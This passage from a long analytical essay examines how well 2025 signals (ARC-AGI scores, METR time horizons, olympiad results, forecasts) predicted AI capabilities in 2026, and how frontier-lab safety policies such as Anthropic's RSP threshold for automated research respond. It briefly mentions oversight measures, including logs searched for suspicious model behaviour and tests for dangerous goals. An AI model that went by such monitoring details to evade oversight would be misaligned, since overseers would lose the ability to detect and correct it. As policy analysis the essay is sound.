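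Later work was less encouraging about such forecasts. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that small changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Govind Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared six methods, including one based on a general factor like Ruan's. They chose a different method for their own forecasts and warned that it might be too conservative because it left out the gains from longer reasoning that o1 and o3 had brought.

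### Fine-tuning weak models to see an ability early

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which every available model still scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they report that fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and that with more examples it appears in weaker models still. They fine-tuned models of several strengths on different amounts of data and recorded how strong a model had to be to beat chance with each amount. They then fitted a curve to those points and extended it towards almost no data to predict how strong a model must be to do the task from a few examples in its input.

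They checked this on four established tests, including school mathematics problems, on which stronger models had already improved suddenly. In the best cases, they could use small models to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would succeed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so this method would give slightly less than a year's warning.

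A fourfold lead in computing power would not have been enough for GPT-3. OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so the largest, which was about 13 times the size of the next one down, also took about 13 times as much computing power. A fourfold lead works only if developers scale up in small steps or train and test intermediate models along the way.

There may also be no exact model size at which a skill appears. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times, changing only the random starting conditions. On some tasks, some runs learned the skill while others failed almost completely, and making the model larger changed the share of runs that succeeded. A company that trains one frontier model at a time sees only one of the possible outcomes. For such skills, even a perfect forecast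 could only give the odds that the next model will have them.

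## How well did the signals of 2025 foretell 2026?

The signals by the end of 2025 correctly indicated that models would improve at mathematics and software, but most underestimated how fast. They were a much less reliable guide to generality. On ARC-AGI, the best-known series of tests for unfamiliar problems, models went from almost nothing to almost full marks on each new version, so a low score was little help in predicting the next year's results. People who warned that models generalise badly have so far been right about open-ended work, but models achieved far more in 2026 than those warnings suggested.

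### Three tests, and a fresh start on each

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, alongside his definition of developer-aware generalisation. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models made little progress on the test for five years. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's cost limit and 87.5 percent with much more computing power.

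A general ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles should have carried over to harder puzzles in the same format, but o3 scored only 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Scores on that test then rose too. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize, an annual contest for systems that run offline, scored 24.03 percent, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try. A model gets 100 percent if it finishes every level in no more actions than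 they did.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's standard set-up carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when a session gets long.

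### Faster learning, or practice with the format?

Preparing for a known format can raise ARC scores substantially. Faisal reports that one contest entry, a model with only 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. A model that small has very little general ability, yet it scored more than ten times o3's result on that test.

Software around a model can do the same job as training. In July, Zeng and colleagues introduced Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With no change to any model's weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99 percent on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95 percent, compared with 13 percent without Schema. But the designers knew what kind of game to expect, and they reran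 the lowest-scoring games at greater expense and kept the better result for each. The models could evidently reason well enough to play once people had given them a method, but these results don't show whether they could have found the method themselves.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that used an open model, ran on a single graphics card, and scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The model was never trained on the test games. The entry learned each game by trying short sequences of actions and recording which rules it had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than one idea.

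The adapted set-up that Astra used has no such method built in. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings, retained reasoning and condensed history, which are available for any task. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Its earlier score was low partly because the test software made it forget. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapted set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with people, while the standard one is better for comparing companies.

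The software can't fully explain Astra's 99.9 percent score, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to it, because the best score on the standard set-up also rose from under 8 to nearly 63 percent between July and September. Astra also played more efficiently the longer it reasoned. It scored 38.6 percent at medium effort for about $48,000, and 62.7 percent at maximum effort for about $26,000, because it needed fewer moves. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, written in a shorthand it had made up.

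Models therefore probably got better at learning unfamiliar games, which fits the rise in learning scores on Earthborne Rangers that autumn. But OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar small games after March, and the scores would look the same. In that case Chollet would call most of the gain local generalisation.

The low starting scores are the bigger problem for early warning. ARC Prize designs each version around what people can do and current models can't, so the first scores are almost bound to be low. The score of 0.51 percent in March 2026 could have reassured a government, but less than six months later a model played the games better than most people. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans for early 2027, will test whether models can create new ideas, and its first scores will probably be just as low and uninformative. Testers would learn more by taking models that finished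 training before the launch and running them from the first day with the ordinary memory settings switched on.

### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems. The companies credited general methods rather than software built for the contest. The models wrote proofs that human markers had to read, so their abilities seemed to extend beyond problems where a program compares final answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected such fast progress. But olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, and solving them didn't guarantee that the models could do research.

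A year later, the consequences still looked modest. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR thought discovery in mathematics was probably accelerating but found this hard to benchmark.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of these problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. One of the OpenAI papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had not expected anyone to take separately. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*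 (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

The olympiad result was thus a good leading indicator for mathematics, about fifteen months ahead. It was a weak one for generality, because mathematics is among the things models practise most. Being able to check results also makes a model look more capable than it would elsewhere. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

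1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked. But if the task is to choose a company's strategy and nobody can tell the good plans from the bad ones, the success rate stays at 2 percent however many attempts the model makes.

OpenAI's release partly fits this pattern. Leech and colleagues report that the model was given about 4,000 open problems, so its 372 results amount to a success rate of 9 percent. That rate is extraordinary for mathematics, where failed attempts do little harm, but it would be too low for a consultant, whose clients need advice that is right far more often. However, the results took an average of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, so OpenAI didn't get them by running thousands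 of agents on each problem.

The results are also broad within mathematics. Only 21 percent are counterexamples, which a model might find by searching, and most of the rest prove or disprove general statements by argument. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers think the proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 games both draw on the abilities to find a goal, plan, remember and explore. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8 percent on those games after it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. The company wrote that it was "puzzled". Its two settings explain part of the gap, but even triple that score would leave the model far behind a first-time human player.

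Progress can be uneven even between two fields where results can be checked. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra a record score of 170 on the mathematics index but 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Time horizons outran the trend

METR's time horizon is easier to score than most signals, because it gives a number and a growth rate. If the horizon starts at *h*0 and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is

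*h* = *h*0 × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In August 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). GPT-6 Astra came out about 390 days later. METR had estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 165 days since 2023. Starting from GPT-5, those rates predict horizons of about 9 and 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put the actual figure at about 40 hours, or a work week. The trend correctly predicted an increase, but its estimates were too low by a factor of three or four.

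Part of the error came from the measurement. In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. That revision alone would have raised the prediction for Astra from 12 to 18 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, so the 2025 and 2026 figures come from slightly different tests.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR made a forecast that allowed for faster growth. She predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. The November figure is close to the top of her range.

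A forecaster who knew how task difficulty rises with length would have expected growth in time horizons to slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models had covered most of the easier range before 2025. Growth sped up anyway, which makes the later gains more impressive than they look on the chart.

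Some people drew the opposite lesson from GPT-5 at the time. One reader in the same LessWrong discussion called its result strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project had published in April 2025. The doubt was fair for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they revised to about 75 percent in July. But slower progress in 2025 didn't rule out acceleration in 2026.

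None of this measures transfer. METR's main tasks are in software and related technical work, where companies train models hardest, so a forecaster could have predicted every horizon correctly without knowing whether models were improving at anything else. Kinniment and colleagues also warn in the title of METR's November update that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

### The optimists and the sceptics

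In June 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, made the clearest prediction that narrow RL would become general. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that RL was producing brittle models because developers trained them on a few narrow tasks. They expected that training on thousands of varied environments would produce models that could adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, as GPT-3 could after seeing a few examples.

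They also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who took five minutes on each and never stopped would need about six years. If RL used as much computing power as pretraining does, it would use about a thousand times as much as DeepSeek did, and so need about 6,000 years of tasks. They rounded this to 10,000 years because nobody knows how often future training runs will repeat each task.

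Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks of eight hours each. Barber and Denain found prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so the whole set would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. Barnett and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper source of tasks, which they call replication training. The model has to rebuild existing software from a detailed specification, and a program checks whether the copy behaves like the original.

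The first part of the forecast came true quickly. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had built over 1,800 synthetic environments, and other developers were buying tasks on a large scale. By autumn 2026, models had also become better at learning unfamiliar games. But no company has published how many years of tasks it uses, and outsiders can't tell whether the variety of tasks caused the improvement. The most accurate part of the forecast was Barnett and colleagues' doubt that replication training would produce competent management or planning outside software, which are roughly the areas where models still fall short.

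Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more pessimistic, telling Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but will probably have a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100. The uneven results of 2026 fit his description fairly well, but a model that learns hidden games in fewer moves than most people do is harder to reconcile with it, unless the model had practised on many similar games.

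A week later, Patel (2025) applied the same worry to the future in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that most jobs consist of small tasks specific to a workplace. A biologist who has to recognise a certain kind of cell on one laboratory's slides can't wait for a company to build a training programme for it. Patel expected it to be five to ten more years before models could learn on the job as people do. He also noted that RLVR had no well-established public trend like the one for pretraining. The best attempt at one, by Toby Ord, suggested that a gain equal to one GPT generation would take about a million times more RL.

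Ord's figure implied that RL would add little in 2026. The gains were much larger, although better pretraining and longer reasoning also contributed. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build general AI. That hasn't happened, but METR estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's research. This weakens a related argument, that AI would not help with such research soon because the companies were buying training tasks. Patel's observation that models become impressive faster than they become useful has held up better. Within one autumn, models proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's help but, as Hong found, fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

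### Scoring them together

Lead time is the time between a signal and the change it pointed to. The last row dates from after 2025 but belongs with the other ARC results.

| Signal or forecast | Date | What it implied | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 scores 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test | December 2024 | Models can solve unfamiliar puzzles | 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at first, then over 90% for the 2026 contest winner | 24 months, after an early false alarm |
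| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | Very fast progress, with AI speeding up research | About 75% of the forecast pace by July 2026; AI's effect on research ahead of schedule by November | About 19 months |
| o3 scores 3% on ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Models are far from solving such puzzles | The gap closed within 19 months | None: false reassurance |
| Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment" | June 2025 | Varied RL will bring fast learning of new tasks | Faster learning of games by autumn 2026, cause unknown | About 15 months, if the cause is right |
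| Olympiad gold standard | July 2025 | Research mathematics may follow | Hundreds of open problems solved | About 15 months |
| METR's trends, from GPT-5 | August 2025 | Tasks of 9 to 12 hours by September 2026 | About 40 hours | 13 months, but far too low |
| Sutskever on generalisation | November 2025 | Weakness outside practised fields | Open-ended work still below professional standard; strong results on new games | Not yet settled |
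| Patel on learning at work | December 2025 | Slow progress on most jobs | Mostly right about usefulness, too low on technical skill | Not yet settled |
| Frontier models score under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Models can't learn unfamiliar games | 99.9% with the adapted set-up | None: overturned in under six months |

The long lead times make the signals look more predictive than they were. Nobody had stated in July 2025 that an olympiad medal meant open problems would be solved by October 2026, and someone choosing signals then could just as easily have picked o3's result on the first ARC-AGI test, which misled people for months. The METR trends and the *AI 2027* figures are the easiest to score because they came with numbers and dates, and they missed in opposite directions. Neither covered a field that developers had deliberately left out of training, so the table contains no direct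 forecast of transfer to check against later results.

### What the November forecasts rest on

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecast relied on METR's time horizons, but by August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with that measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other measures, companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

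On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

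Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, along with its guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (2^0.8 is about 1.74). That would put the world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

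They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

- If progress simply continues at its recent pace, their measure of research judgement reaches the required level in July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI has automated point to late 2027.
- Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028.
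- Their full model, restricted to the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

Most of these inputs measure speed, which can rise even if AI improves only at work that can be checked. METR's estimate concerns the pace of Anthropic's AI progress, not the range of fields in which its models have improved. AI that writes and tests code well can make a programmer faster without having learned anything about law or management. Self-reports can also overstate the gains, as the forecasters acknowledge.

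Research judgement comes closest to general capability, but the forecasting model's estimate of it is inferred from the speed of progress. In the simulated futures that match METR's figure, AI had typically reached the judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. Direct tests have been much less favourable. On TASTE, most AI models did no better than guessing, and experts rejected the papers that agents wrote by themselves. If AI is speeding up research mainly by running more experiments and writing more code, the forecasting model may be overestimating AI's judgement, and the February date is too early.

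Keeping only the simulated futures that match what happened has another weakness. When an event that a model considered very unlikely seems to have happened, either the event was a rare one or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the few simulations that fit are a poor basis for the next forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. METR's estimate is also imprecise, as METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The same conversion turns that range into an AI speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and the lower end would hardly have required new forecasts.

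A superhuman AI researcher could also arrive without much transfer. The companies can train for AI research directly because they employ thousands of people who do it, hold records of their work, and can measure many of the results. Such a system might then build training environments for law, medicine and management far faster than people can, and AI would become broad by being trained in each field. The forecast for all white-collar work could therefore come true while the transfer ratio stayed low, and outsiders watching only for transfer would get no warning.

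## Which existing rules and company policies act on such signals?

No major law or company policy requires anyone to act because a model's skills are spreading to fields it wasn't trained in. The existing rules apply when a model becomes dangerous in a particular field, when its training uses a certain amount of computing power, or when AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for research speed comes closest to covering this spread, and the company stated on 10 November 2026 that it had met that threshold. Among the laws, the European Union's AI Act leaves the most room for a measure of generality.

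### If a model can do X

Most of the companies' policies follow the if-then pattern described in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the weights. Karnofsky thought that no model was yet capable enough to pose such risks. Such commitments let companies and governments prepare without slowing anything down in the meantime. A follow-up paper in December (Karnofsky 2024) covered which capabilities could serve as tripwires.

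Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests extending the idea to an agreement between the most powerful countries, which would check each other's compliance. One critic objected that everyone would race to the brink and hope to stop there. Stopping would also require recognising the danger early enough.

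Growing generality is an awkward trigger for safeguards. A developer that finds its model can help with chemical weapons knows roughly what to protect against, but it has much less idea if the model is getting better at everything.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. For early warning, Anthropic also aimed to test models while they were still a factor of six short of the dangerous level in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. It dropped this fixed margin in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise one.

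The October 2024 version also added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development, partly because Anthropic thought this ability might be an early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. That reason concerns general capability, although the threshold covered only AI research.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, supported the change. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers public goals. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* correctly adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the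 policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments, which means the original promise was weaker than many readers thought.

### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. In the first, the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

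- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

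Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Over two such years, it grows 81-fold. To match that in one year while computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

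Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the calculation a step further. She assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*C*):

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises it to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, but such self-reports are often too high. Cotra's formula is also very simple, and a different balance between labour and computing power would change the answer a lot.

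Anthropic has repeatedly reworded the threshold. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. In July it also excluded the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing below its old pace. The company explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

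The second route depends on capabilities as a whole, so a model that improved in many fields would move Anthropic towards the threshold, whether its skills had spread from one field to others or Anthropic had trained it separately in each. Anthropic could stay below the threshold if skills spread from code to law and medicine without speeding up AI development, because the doubling has to come partly from automated research.

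### Watching the slope of an index

Anthropic tracks the rate of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one figure. An analyst fits one line to the scores of earlier models and another to those of recent models, then divides the second slope by the first. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9.

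The ratio came into dispute after Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend for Anthropic's earlier models in April 2026. One unusually good model could mark the start of faster progress or a one-time jump, for instance because it was larger than its predecessors, and only later models' scores can distinguish the two. Suppose an index rises steadily by 10 points a year, except that one model adds an extra 8. A line fitted across that year will be much too steep, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump.

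In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single step. He finds that reading untenable once the scores of Anthropic's internal models are included, which raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who watch the public index therefore get the signal late, because the models that would confirm it haven't been released.

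### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR checked Anthropic's account from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

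METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks and takes March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The figures depend considerably on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
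| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

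None of these figures measures transfer, and Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But Anthropic may have shown METR the data needed to study transfer. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists metrics on reinforcement learning and "training compute in each domain" among the material it received. If "domain" means a subject such as code or law, someone with the same access could compare how much a model was trained in each subject with how much it improved there. METR used the access to investigate how fast Anthropic was progressing and why.

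Readers can check little of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the project, writes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

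### A factor of 1.97

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

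In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. It also thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed its "early warning threshold" by then, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and two is tiny as a measurement, but it determines whether a threshold set at exactly two triggers any action.

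METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February, more harshly. It found that the company had relied on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which the August report did to some extent.

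### Met by expectation

Because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it announced in documents for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

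The day before that last filing, Anthropic published documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the documentation is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Cotra, writing on 6 November, thought METR's evidence was enough to conclude, without forecasts, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

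The word "expect" is the most useful part of the policy for early warning, because test scores reflect research that has already happened, and a company that waits for them will act late. But a company can also adjust an expectation more easily to suit itself, in either direction. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not discuss. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic was right to treat the signal as triggered.

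### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, the company plans four kinds of work at this level:

- ambitious research projects to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals
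- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do

Anthropic must also publish risk reports on this work, with outside review. It had launched the security projects by April, so part of the response was under way before the threshold was met. The policy sets a much tougher standard for the industry as a whole. Developers should have a strong argument that no user, employee or AI system, even with the backing of a leading state, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

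The firmest duty is to get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic met the threshold through expected progress but has said Mythos 5.2 did not cross it, so it could argue that this duty hasn't begun. The next risk report is due by about February 2027, six months after the last, and will show how the company interprets the rule.

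The policy requires a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic can't match them. The first is unlikely by the company's own account. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from 30 November in which chief executive Dario Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

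The same passage nevertheless announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps are costly, and they came within three weeks of the filing. But Amodei attributed the training delay to a higher standard the company had recently set itself, and the passage doesn't mention the threshold. The delay may well have had the same causes as the November declaration, but it isn't an example of a company carrying out an if-then commitment.

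### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties protections to a model's capability in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each field has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for self-improvement if its help, measured against a 2024 baseline, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

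The High level serves as a warning of the Critical level, but the gap between them is wide. If OpenAI progressed at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, it would produce a new generation of models in half the time it took before, and would still be far below Critical on that measure. OpenAI also listed topics to study without attaching protections to them. One of these, models' ability to work independently for long periods, is the closest the framework comes to covering general ability.

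The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In AI research, a model reaches the first "critical capability level" once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the framework doesn't quantify "substantially". A model reaches the next level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

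Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80, tests are six months apart, and scores rise by 10 points between tests. The alert should then be at 70 or lower. If progress doubles to 20 points, a model that scored 69 and raised no alert could be at 89 by the next test. Alert thresholds therefore need to be lowered when progress speeds up, so a good measure of the pace is useful even to a company that cares only about particular dangers.

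### "Significant generality" in European law

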